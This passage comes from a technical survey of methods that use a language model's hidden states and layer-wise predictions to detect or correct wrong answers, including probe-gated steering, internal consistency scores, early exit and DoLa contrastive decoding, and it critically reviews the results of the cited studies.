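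A calculator would be a much better check on sums, because it computes the answer from the question without using the hidden state. Another language model could check answers outside arithmetic, but different models also make many of the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, depending on the question.

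Better models don't seem to solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the votes alone.

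### Consistent models that repeat mistakes

A single model can also agree with itself because it makes the same mistake twice. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) provides evidence that this matters in practice. It compares outputs with other outputs and doesn't look at hidden states. In each test, a model produces something that has to meet a criterion, then responds to a second prompt that checks it. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then answers the rewritten question.

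Mancoridis and Hitzig ran tests of this kind on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They compared each model's consistency with how often it reproduced clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions. In the fitted statistical model, going from chance-level to perfect consistency roughly triples the odds of reproducing a mistake.

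One explanation is that a model that only partly understands a concept applies it the same way both times. The link weakened substantially when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, which checks whether a model will endorse a right answer that it has supported with incomplete reasoning. Similarly, in some of the confirmed triage mistakes, the model's advice is broadly right but leaves out safety warnings or the signs that a patient needs urgent care.

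The evidence is observational and rests on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept, so the result doesn't help identify which of a model's answers to distrust. A model that tends to say yes may also look consistent, because it will endorse whatever it has just written. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency. The study is still evidence against using a model's agreement with itself as a general sign of reliability, but it applies to checks on hidden states only by analogy.

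### Withholding the answer

If the output and the internal reading disagree and neither is very reliable, withholding the answer may be better than choosing between them. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores $-w$ and a withheld one scores 0. In the addition check with $\delta = 0$, overriding the 1,240 disputed digits leaves 610 right and 630 wrong, for a total score of $610 - 630w$. Withholding them is better if $w$ is above 0.97. With $\delta = 0.1$, the overrides are more reliable, and withholding is better only if $w$ is above about 1.8.

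Withholding at $\delta = 0$ would leave 87.6% of the digits, and 92.6% of those would be correct, but it would discard 512 correct digits in every 10,000. A sum with a missing digit is of little use, so in practice a disagreement would be a reason to send the whole sum to a calculator.

Some methods steer a model toward saying that it doesn't know. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested this on three models with 4,000 trivia questions. It compared steering on every question with steering only where a probe fired. At strengths where the two approaches had equal downsides, the probe-gated version increased abstentions more on errors where the model was uncertain. The increases were 29 percentage points against 25 for LLaMA, 25 against 12 for Qwen, and 17 against 15 for Gemma.

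In all three models, the probe flagged confident errors less often than uncertain ones, by 21 to 32 percentage points. A gate like this will therefore miss many of the errors that users are least likely to notice.

### Acting only on low scores

The break-even condition applies to any group of outputs, so a change that lowers accuracy overall can still raise it within a group where the model is usually wrong. Suppose that asking a model to revise its answers fixes 20% of the wrong ones and spoils 30% of the right ones. If the model starts at 70% accuracy, revising every answer would lower accuracy to 55%. But if a detector can pick out a group in which only 20% of the answers are right, revising only that group would raise the group's accuracy to 30%. At these rates, revision helps any group whose original accuracy is below 40%.

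*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiLaVe, a detector that estimates whether a model's final answer is right. It reads the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at five layers for each of the last 16 tokens of a worked solution. A set of decision trees makes an estimate from each hidden state, and LiLaVe averages the 80 estimates. On five sets of math problems, its AUROC ranged from 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.63 to 0.81 for a score based on the model's own token probabilities.

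When the model revised all of its own solutions, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 percentage points. When it revised only those with a LiLaVe score below a threshold, accuracy rose considerably on linear equations and on a harder set of word problems, and rose less on two other sets.

The best threshold varied from 0.41 to 0.81 across the four sets, and Piotrowski and colleagues say that users have to tune it for their own data. The gains they plot are somewhat inflated. They tried thresholds that include one at which the model revises nothing, so the best result on any set of questions can never be worse than the original accuracy. Some of the smaller improvements may be due to choosing the threshold that happened to do best.

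They also used the score to decide when to take a vote. If the first answer scored well, they kept it. Otherwise, they sampled more answers and chose the most common one. With a limited number of samples, this was more accurate than voting on every question. Unlike an override, this method doesn't require reading the right answer from the model's internal representations.

Li and Li's results on Phi-3.5-mini show how much accuracy can rise just from selecting which decisions to steer. When they steered in a random direction only where the probe fired, they still gained a net 14 right decisions. The probe had fired on more wrong decisions than right ones, so almost any disturbance could correct more decisions than it could spoil. The chosen direction gained a net 55, so it added something beyond the selection, but a comparison with no steering would have attributed all 55 to the direction.

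### Leaving the model alone unless the gain is clear

Steering a model toward correctness has had mixed results when there is no reliable way to choose which cases to steer. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) steered a model on 512 arithmetic reasoning problems. Some answers improved and others got worse, with no consistent net gain. More frequent steering changed more answers, mostly for the worse.

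Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, try to prevent this by choosing the strength of steering from the predicted error. They train a linear probe to estimate the model's error, which they define as one minus the probability it gives to the right answer. They then look for the smallest change $v$ to the hidden state $h$ that brings the estimate $w^\top h$ down to a threshold $\alpha$. The solution is

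$$v = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } w^\top h \le \alpha \\[4pt] \dfrac{\alpha - w^\top h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w & \text{if } w^\top h > \alpha \end{cases}$$

If the threshold is 0.3 and the estimated error is 0.7, the method shifts the hidden state along $w$ until the estimate is 0.3. If the estimate is already 0.2, nothing changes. (The paper also prints a shorter formula for the steering strength, $\max\big(0, (\alpha - w^\top h)/\lVert w\rVert^2\big)$, but its sign is wrong. It would steer only the hidden states that need no steering.)

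The steering vector here doesn't point toward a particular answer. It points toward hidden states for which the probe predicts less error, and the readout still has to turn the new state into the right token. A lower estimate is no guarantee of that, so Hedström and colleagues test the effect on separate labelled examples before they use a threshold. They accept one only if it raises accuracy on $N$ such examples by more than

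$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\beta)}{2N}}$$

where $M$ is the number of thresholds they try and $\beta$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, which they set to 0.01. If no threshold passes, the method leaves the model alone. They call this abstention, although the model still gives its usual answer.

Small gains need many examples to meet this requirement. With ten candidate thresholds and 1,000 examples, accuracy would have to rise by more than 6.2 percentage points. The addition check gained 3.3 points on Qwen3-4B's digits, so it would need about 3,500 independent examples to pass. The true requirement may be stricter, because the bound uses a form of Hoeffding's inequality for quantities with a range of 1. The change on a single question can be −1, 0 or 1, a range of 2, which would double the required gain.

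The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, so a new task or a different prompt needs a new test. Methods that let a model stop at an earlier layer use similar statistical guarantees.

Among the errors that changed when Li and Li applied steering, 58% on Qwen3-4B and 63% on Gemma-2-9B changed to the right decision. The samples were too small to rule out a much lower rate, so Li and Li declined to count either result as a repair.

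Hedström and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing steering methods on several tasks and model families. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) later tested their method on reducing toxic text and found that it consistently improved on an older steering method. But in most settings, the paper's own method kept more of the model's general ability for the same reduction in toxicity.

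## Agreement between layers as a sign of a correct answer

To revise or steer only the outputs that are probably wrong, we need a score that identifies them. LiLaVe learned its score from labelled solutions. *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score that doesn't need labels, called *internal consistency*. It is computed by using the logit lens to decode an answer at every layer, then counting how many of those answers match the final one. An answer may be more likely to be right if most layers agree on it.

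### Counting the layers that agree

Let $\hat y^\ell$ be the answer that the lens decodes from layer $\ell$ at the position where the model gives its answer, and let $\hat y^L$ be the answer from the last of $L$ layers. Then

$$\mathrm{IC} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^\ell = \hat y^L\big]$$

is the share of earlier layers that match the final answer. To take an invented example, suppose a model with nine layers answers a true-or-false question. The first eight layers give F, T, F, T, F, T, T, T and the last gives T. Five of the eight match, so the score is 0.625.

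Raw lens readings are too biased for this to work well. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about made-up creatures, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. That layer would therefore raise the score of every "True" answer and lower the score of every "False" one. To correct for this, Xie and colleagues use each layer's median probability over the dataset as its threshold. This requires no labels, like the correction that worked for Qwen3-0.6B's bias toward YES.

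The score mostly reflects how early the model settles on its answer. Suppose that layers up to a relative depth $d$ are no better than coin flips and that all later layers give the final answer. Half of the early layers will match by luck, so

$$\mathrm{IC} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}d + (1-d) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}d$$

This is a simplification, but Xie and colleagues did find that early layers were mostly noise. In one of their puzzles, the model has to decide whether Polly, a "jompus", is amenable. They sampled several chains of reasoning from Mistral-7B. The one with the highest score, 0.875, followed the stated rules and correctly answered "False". The one with the lowest, 0.656, included a made-up rule that jompuses are "impuses" and answered "True". By the formula, the model settled about 25% of the way through its layers for the correct answer and 69% for the wrong one.

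### Weighting a vote

Xie and colleagues use internal consistency scores to improve self-consistency voting. For each answer, they add up the scores of all the samples that ended with it, rather than counting each sample as one vote, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Suppose $n_A$ samples give the majority answer with an average score of $c_A$, and $n_B$ give the minority answer with an average of $c_B$. The minority wins if

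$$\frac{c_B}{c_A} > \frac{n_A}{n_B}$$

The method can change only close votes. In the Polly puzzle, the highest score (0.875) is 1.33 times the lowest (0.656). Even if every "False" had received the highest score and every "True" the lowest, weighting could have overturned a 22 to 18 majority for "True" but not a 23 to 17 majority.

They tested it on four open models from 2023 and four sets of true-or-false questions. BoolQ's questions are about a short passage, CoinFlip's are about a coin after a series of flips, and those in PrOntoQA and ProofWriter require three-step deductions. Each vote used 40 samples. The table gives average accuracy over the four sets, first when the model reasoned step by step and then when it broke the question into smaller ones. Accuracy is measured after shifting the threshold so that half of the answers are "True".

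| Model | Plain vote | Final-layer margin | Internal consistency | Trained layer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 61.8 / 69.8 | 62.2 / 70.3 | 62.4 / 71.0 | 63.8 / 73.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 68.9 / 79.1 | 69.9 / 79.6 | 70.6 / 79.4 | 71.2 / 80.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 / 78.4 | 74.9 / 79.2 | 76.1 / 79.1 | 76.8 / 81.2 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 79.6 / 83.1 | 80.1 / 83.6 | 80.6 / 83.2 | 81.1 / 84.4 |

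Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8% to 4.9%, which match the gain over a single greedy answer with step-by-step reasoning. Most of that gain comes from voting. Internal consistency added 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points over the plain vote. On individual tasks, its effect ranged from a gain of 3.0 points to a loss of 1.0.

The final-layer margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the model's top two answers, is an important comparison because it doesn't use earlier layers. Internal consistency did better than the margin on all four models when they reasoned step by step, but slightly worse on three of the four when they broke the question into parts.

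Counting every layer equally wastes information. When Xie and colleagues learned one weight per layer, the gain over the plain vote rose to between 1.3 and 3.6 points. Unlike equal weighting, this requires labels, and they used 500 labelled questions. CoinFlip has only 500 questions in total, so it is unclear which ones they set aside for training. But weights learned on PrOntoQA did about as well on CoinFlip, so training on the test questions can't explain the gain there.

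### Do wrong answers settle later?

If internal consistency mostly measures how early a model settles on an answer, it can detect errors only to the extent that models settle later on wrong answers than on right ones. For *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) gave five models of 7 to 13 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, and used the tuned lens to find the layer after which the top answer no longer changed.

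Wrong answers tended to settle in later layers in most cases, but the link was weak. Of the 85 correlations in the paper's table, 81 are positive and the highest is 0.484. 58 of them (68%) are below 0.3, although the paper's text gives that share as 80%. If half the answers were wrong, and the settling depths of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67.

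The average probability of the top answer jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong, but afterward it stayed lower for wrong answers. The final probabilities therefore already partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, which may be why the final-layer margin was so hard to beat in the voting experiment.

On BoolQ, which both studies used, Kim and colleagues found some of their weakest correlations, including a few negative ones, and Xie and colleagues' untrained weighting gained only about half a point, less than on any other dataset.

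### Using more than a yes or no from each layer

Checking only whether a layer's answer matches the final one ignores how strongly the layer favours that final answer. The classifier in *LLM Microscope*, by Liu and colleagues, uses more of this information. For each layer, it receives the rank of the emitted token, the entropy of the lens distribution (how widely the probability is spread), and the cross-entropy $-\log q_\ell(y)$, which is low when layer $\ell$ gives the emitted token $y$ a high probability. Internal consistency is close to a special case that counts only the layers where the rank is 1.

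On six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, the classifier's AUROC was 0.75 to 0.85 on trivia questions and 0.71 to 0.94 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Asking the models how confident they were in the answers they had just given worked less well for most of the models, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.78 on trivia and 0.50 to 0.63 on MMLU.

The most important features in all six models were the entropy and cross-entropy of the final layer. But a classifier trained on all the other layers outperformed one trained on the final layer alone, so the earlier layers also contain useful information. Features from about the last five layers ranked highly too, so many of the useful layers are near the end. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a similar pattern: the lens's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones most clearly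 at the final layer and less clearly several layers before it.

Liu and colleagues also found that features from very early layers predicted correctness on trivia about as well as features from late layers, and they take this as evidence that the information is available early. But the lens distribution at an early layer may be much the same for every question, in which case the rank and cross-entropy mainly identify which token the model emitted. A refusal that begins with "I" would then be easy to recognise, which would help predict correctness because Liu and colleagues mark unattempted questions as wrong. A classifier that received only the emitted token would be a good control.

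### Comparing hidden states across sampled answers

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, compare different samples at one layer instead of different layers in one sample. They group the samples by answer and score each answer $a$ by

$$V(a) = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sim}(a) + (1-\lambda)\cdot \mathrm{freq}(a)$$

where $\mathrm{freq}(a)$ is the share of samples that gave $a$ and $\mathrm{sim}(a)$ is the average cosine similarity between their hidden states just before the answer. The idea is that if the same answer comes from very different internal states, the reasoning behind it may be unsound. They choose the layer and $\lambda$ using half of the labelled questions. The best $\lambda$ for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.43, at which a lead of one vote in 12 counts as much as a difference of 0.11 in similarity.

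They tested four models of two to 27 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. On questions where the samples disagreed, the average gain over a plain vote was 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points. The gain over all questions would be smaller, because the method of choosing among samples makes no difference when they all give the same answer.

A version that used only the written responses, with a separate language model judging how far they supported one another, obtained between 58% and 94% of the gain from hidden states, depending on the model. Some of the remaining gain may come from breaking ties. With six samples, a vote can easily split three to three. The plain vote then takes whichever answer came last, while $V$ can use the similarity. The gains were larger with six samples than with 12, which is consistent with this explanation.

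Jiang and colleagues also tried a sparse version, which first converts each hidden state into a small number of active features. For questions with two almost equally common answers, they had another model, DeepSeek-R1, judge which group of responses reasoned more coherently. The sparse version's similarity measure matched these judgments in 82% to 99% of cases, compared with only 45% to 73% for the version using raw hidden states. Yet the two versions improved accuracy by almost the same amount, so coherent reasoning seems only loosely related to correct answers on these close questions. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors remain a problem, since a model can repeatedly reach the same wrong answer with similar hidden states.

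### When the middle layers are wrong and the answer is right

The strongest evidence against treating disagreement between layers as a sign of error comes from *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Deng studied 17 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In many of them, middle layers favoured a wrong answer that later layers corrected, which Deng calls *late rescue*.

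The main test used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word or phrase that reverses the right answer. An invented example would be "The mushroom is safe to eat" and "The mushroom is not safe to eat", followed by a question with the possible answers "yes" and "no". For each prompt, the margin $m(\ell)$ is the lens's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" at layer $\ell$. Deng subtracts one margin from the other:

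$$D(\ell) = m_{\text{safe}}(\ell) - m_{\text{not safe}}(\ell)$$

If a layer is biased toward "yes", the bias raises both margins equally and cancels out in $D(\ell)$. A layer that favours the right answer to both prompts has $m_{\text{safe}} > 0 > m_{\text{not safe}}$, so $D(\ell)$ is positive. When $D(\ell)$ is negative, the layer must favour the wrong answer to at least one prompt. Deng measures how far $D(\ell)$ moves in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of the network's depth, and calls this the *wrong-dip*. The dips appeared even though the models' final answers were right for at least 97% of the pairs.

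A lens can misread a hidden state, so Deng also ran a transplantation test, copying the hidden state from a middle layer into the model while it processed a neutral prompt and letting the remaining layers finish. The transplanted states pushed the model toward the wrong word, so at least part of the wrong preference came from the hidden state rather than the lens. In the original run, later layers can still draw on the rest of the prompt, including the word "not", which may be how they correct the answer.

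For Llama-3-8B, the lens greatly exaggerated the dip, giving an average of 0.72 compared with 0.023 in the transplantation test. Internal consistency relies on the same kind of lens, so some of the disagreement it measures between layers may not exist in the model.

Deng then weakened the late layers to see whether they were responsible for the correction. Removing the contributions of the last 15% of layers entirely lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy only from 98% to 95%. But the answers changed for 11.0% of the pairs in the third with the deepest dips and for none in the third with the shallowest. On another set of prompts, about who did what to whom, the figures were 29.3% and 3.4%. Most pairs with deep dips kept the same answer, so the last layers can't be doing all of the correcting.

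Late rescue could leave a right answer with very low internal consistency. In Qwen2.5-32B, the lens's answer stopped differing from the output at 55–59% of the network's depth on average. If every layer before that point gave the wrong answer, the right answer would score only about 0.43, well below the 0.656 that the wrong answer scored in the Polly puzzle. This is a worst case, since some early layers would probably match the output.

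Training can also change how much layers disagree without changing accuracy. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without a penalty on wrong preferences in the middle layers. Both versions answered all 142 held-out items correctly, but the average dip in the transplantation test was 0.043 with the penalty and 0.360 without it. A threshold for internal consistency chosen on one version could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

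These results show that layers can disagree even when the answer is correct. Disagreement could still be related to errors, but the models made too few errors for a comparison between right and wrong answers. Most of the evidence comes from artificial prompts with one-word answers, and Deng couldn't establish whether the same mechanism matters when models write freely.

### Difficulty and answer format

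A score can detect errors well across many questions and still be useless for choosing among answers to one of them. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right, and internal consistency is always 0.9 on easy questions and 0.6 on hard ones. Then 75% of right answers come from easy questions and 87.5% of wrong answers come from hard ones, so

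$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) \approx 0.81$$

This score would not change the result of a vote, because every sampled answer to the same question would have the same weight. It could still help decide which questions to send to a better model.

Real scores seem to reflect both how hard a question is and whether a particular answer is right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass their hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. Early in the reasoning, a trained probe on the hidden states added little across questions after accounting for difficulty, but it could still separate right and wrong answers to the same question. For the count of matching layers, which needs no training, the best evidence of information beyond difficulty is the small improvement in Xie and colleagues'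 weighted votes.

The format of the answer can distort the score. Xie and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning lowered internal consistency even though it improved accuracy, while adding worked examples to the prompt generally raised it. Scores from different prompts are therefore not comparable. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the model as first selecting the content of an answer and then attaching it to a letter. If so, a lens used to read the letter will show disagreement between layers until the model attaches one, even when the model chose the content much earlier.

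Deng's results also depend on whether the lens compares the full wording of the options or only their letters. On 96 short stories, the dips were about five times as large with the full wording. Llama-3-8B's accuracy was 54% when it wrote out its choice and 85% when Deng scored the wording of each option directly.

Internal consistency is therefore most informative when it compares sampled answers to the same question, from the same model, with the same prompt and answer format, after correcting each layer's bias. A fixed threshold for flagging answers to different questions will often pick out hard questions or unfamiliar formats. Adding other signals may help with unfamiliar data. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) combined hidden states, token probabilities and attention in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, and found that this helped most on data unlike the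 training set, where any single signal was weakest.

A newer alternative for voting needs no access to hidden states or even token probabilities. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) regenerate parts of the model's reasoning and give more weight to answers that keep reappearing. Across five reasoning models, this matched the best accuracy of a plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

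## Changing the output with predictions from earlier layers

Internal consistency uses disagreement between layers to judge an answer. Early exit and contrastive decoding use it to change the answer, in opposite ways. Both use a logit lens to get a prediction from an earlier layer. Early exit is meant for cases where the later layers go wrong, so it outputs the earlier prediction instead of the final one. Contrastive decoding lowers the scores of the tokens the earlier layer favoured, because it is meant for cases where that layer is wrong.

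### When later layers copy mistakes from the prompt

Early exit began as a way to save computation by skipping the remaining layers when a middle layer already predicts the right token. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed that it can also make answers more accurate. They gave the model prompts with up to 40 examples, all wrongly labeled, then asked it to label a new item. In a toy version of the task, the examples label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", and the model has to classify beet.

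Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models of up to 20 billion parameters on 14 datasets of real text, such as tweets and financial news. GPT-J (six billion parameters) was on average 28 percentage points less accurate with 40 wrong examples in the prompt than with 40 right ones. Yet when they used the logit lens to read predictions from the early layers, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt. On all but two datasets, the accuracies separated between layers 13 and 14 of 28, and accuracy with wrong examples then fell. They call this *overthinking*.

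They removed the late attention heads, the late MLPs, or both to find the source of the decline. Removing both amounts to early exit. The table gives average accuracy with incorrect examples, then with correct ones.

| Model | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 / 65.5 | 47.7 / 64.0 | 47.6 / 64.5 | 38.0 / 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 / 54.2 | 44.6 / 53.7 | 46.1 / 54.1 | 42.9 / 52.5 |
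| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 / 61.7 | 46.1 / 62.2 | 44.4 / 60.9 | 44.8 / 56.8 |

In GPT-J, nearly all the damage came from attention, unlike in Venkatesh's counting experiment, where an MLP wrote the wrong number. The evidence from the other two models is much weaker. GPT-NeoX's gain from early exit could easily be chance, since the standard errors are about 1.5 points, and removing its late attention didn't help.

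Halawi and colleagues then looked for attention heads in GPT-J that copy the wrong labels. When the model has to classify beet after examples that label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport", such a head attends to those labels and raises the score of "sport". They ranked the heads on the toy task by how strongly they attend to the labels of same-class examples, and set the outputs of the top five, about 1% of all heads, to zero. On the 14 real datasets, this reduced the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong labels by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with right labels fell little. Removing five random heads had almost no benefit. When half of the labels were wrong, removing the chosen heads reduced the gap by only 15%.

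The later layers aren't always clearly wrong here. Someone who writes 40 examples that consistently call plants "sport" may want the model to use the word that way. Halawi and colleagues reply that people also make consistent mistakes, such as a new programmer who always uses the wrong method name. The examples alone don't show whether the usage is deliberate or a mistake.

Early exit can also discard useful information from right examples. Stopping GPT-J after layer 16 gained 10.3 points with wrong examples and lost 1.5 with right ones. If a share $s$ of prompts contains wrong examples, it raises average accuracy when

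$$10.3\,s > 1.5\,(1-s)$$

or when $s$ is above about 13%. The loss of 1.5 points is no larger than its standard error, so the true break-even share could be quite different.

### An exit threshold with a guarantee

Stopping at the same layer for every prompt doesn't account for how confident the model is on each one. In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) choose the exit layer for each prompt and limit how much the context (worked examples or a supporting passage) may lower accuracy on average.

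At each layer in the second half of the network, the method takes the probability of the top answer as the layer's confidence. It stops at the first layer whose confidence reaches a threshold $\lambda$ and outputs that layer's answer. If no layer reaches $\lambda$, it uses the model's final answer to the question without the context, known as the *zero-shot* answer.

To choose $\lambda$, they compare this procedure with the zero-shot answer on labelled examples:

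$$\ell(\lambda) = \mathbf{1}[\text{procedure is wrong}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{zero-shot answer is wrong}]$$

The loss is 1 when using the context turns a right answer into a wrong one, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value, the risk $R(\lambda)$, is the zero-shot accuracy (without context) minus the procedure's accuracy. Requiring $R(\lambda) \le \epsilon$ therefore means that the procedure's accuracy can be at most $\epsilon$ below the zero-shot accuracy.

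A threshold could have a low average risk on the labelled examples by luck and still have a high risk on future questions. A method called Learn Then Test therefore treats each candidate threshold as unsafe until the labelled examples give strong evidence that it is safe. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold it selects keeps the risk on future questions at or below $\epsilon$.

The test needs losses between 0 and 1. Earlier methods met this requirement by setting negative losses to zero, which throws away every case where the context helped. Wynn and colleagues rescale instead:

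$$\ell' = \frac{\ell+1}{2}, \qquad \epsilon' = \frac{\epsilon+1}{2}$$

The average loss changes in the same way as the limit, so $R' \le \epsilon'$ exactly when $R \le \epsilon$.

To take an invented example, suppose that on 1,000 labelled prompts a threshold fixes 150 answers and spoils 100. The average loss is −0.05, which becomes 0.475 after rescaling. A limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$ becomes 0.525. If the true risk were above the limit, Hoeffding's inequality says that an average this low would have a probability of at most

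$$e^{-2 \times 1000 \times (0.525-0.475)^2} = e^{-5} \approx 0.007$$

so the threshold passes a test at the 1% level. With negative losses set to zero, the average would be 0.10, twice the limit, and the same threshold would fail. Wynn and colleagues use a tighter inequality, but the reasoning is the same. Their rescaling also deals with the range of −1 to 1 that Hedström and colleagues' similar guarantee for steering seems to overlook.

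They tested the method on eight classification tasks with four Llama models of seven or eight billion parameters, and on questions about short passages with an older model, T5-Large. In the classification tasks, they replaced the labels with arbitrary words, such as "river" for world news, and stated the meanings in the prompt, because the models seemed to have memorised the original datasets. Stating the meanings also makes the intended answer clear, since a wrong example contradicts an explicit instruction. Average risk stayed within the chosen limit for every task and model.

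As with steering, the guarantee holds only for prompts from the same distribution as the labelled ones, including the same mix of helpful and misleading context. It also covers only the average over that mix. Suppose 90% of contexts are helpful and raise accuracy by 5 points, while 10% are misleading and lower it by 40. Accuracy still rises by half a point on average, so the procedure meets even a limit of zero. Wynn and colleagues found that the risk on misleading contexts alone sometimes exceeded the limit, even when they set negative losses to zero.

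The fallback also fails to detect most misleading contexts. On the passage questions, the method returned to the zero-shot answer for 3.0% of questions with a misleading passage and 0.9% of those with a helpful one. When it did so for a misleading passage, the zero-shot answer was better than the early-exit answer 71% of the time.

Wynn and colleagues don't allow exits in the first half of the network because layers there are often confident in wrong answers. Exits in the second half need care too, because later layers can correct an earlier mistake (late rescue).

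### Subtracting an earlier prediction

Contrastive decoding favours tokens whose probability rises in the later layers. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" has a high probability at every layer, presumably because it is a familiar city that fits the sentence. The probability of "Olympia", the right answer, rises mainly in the later layers. Subtracting an earlier layer's prediction from the final one should therefore favour "Olympia".

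Their method, DoLa (short for "Decoding by Contrasting Layers"), has four steps for each token:

1. Apply the readout to the final layer $N$ and to a range of earlier layers, which gives the distributions $q_N$ and $q_j$.
2. Find the earlier layer $M$ whose distribution differs most from the final one. The measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

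$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac12(p+q)$$

3. Discard every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the top token's.
4. Score each remaining token $v$ by $\log q_N(v) - \log q_M(v)$, and apply a softmax to the scores.

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of three tokens and two candidate layers:

| | Seattle | Olympia | Spokane | JSD from final layer |
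|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| Layer 24 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.009 |
| Final layer | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.04 | |
| Score against layer 16 | −0.43 | 0.84 | 1.39 | |

Greedy decoding would output "Seattle". DoLa picks layer 16, whose distribution is further from the final one. "Spokane" has the highest score because its probability quadrupled, but its final probability of 0.04 is below the cutoff of 0.052, so the filter removes it. After the softmax, "Olympia" has a probability of 0.78 and "Seattle" 0.22.

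Among tokens that pass the filter, DoLa ignores the order in which the final layer ranks them. A token $b$ overtakes $a$ whenever

$$\frac{q_N(b)}{q_M(b)} > \frac{q_N(a)}{q_M(a)}$$

that is, whenever the layers after $M$ raised $b$ relative to $a$. The rule has no way to tell whether they were right to do so. If the question had asked for the state's largest city and the probabilities had been the same, DoLa would still have replaced "Seattle" with "Olympia".

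### Which layer to subtract

The gap between early and final predictions depends on the kind of word. When LLaMA-7B named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize, the gap stayed large into the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". For words such as "was" and "the", it was small from the middle layers onward. Chuang and colleagues therefore designed DoLa to select a layer for each token, from a range they chose using labelled validation data.

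The best range of layers differed between two tests of factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the highest range worked best for all four sizes of LLaMA. On FACTOR, where the model picks the one factually correct continuation of a passage from four options, the lowest range worked best. Chuang and colleagues attribute this difference to the length of the answers. TruthfulQA's answers are short and depend on a few key words, while FACTOR's are whole sentences made up mostly of ordinary words.

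When the next word is an ordinary one, the model's prediction has usually stopped changing by the later layers. If $q_M$ is almost the same as $q_N$, every plausible token scores close to zero, and tiny differences determine the ranking. A lower layer is less likely to cause this problem, which may be why the choice of layer matters.

*PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DoLa consistently selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 when the range was the upper half of the model and layer 0 when it was the lower half. So the range largely determines which layer's predictions DoLa subtracts, and choosing the range requires labelled examples from a similar task. Choosing a single layer after seeing which one gave the best results is even less reliable, because the best layer for one sample of questions may not be the best for the next.

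### How much accuracy changes

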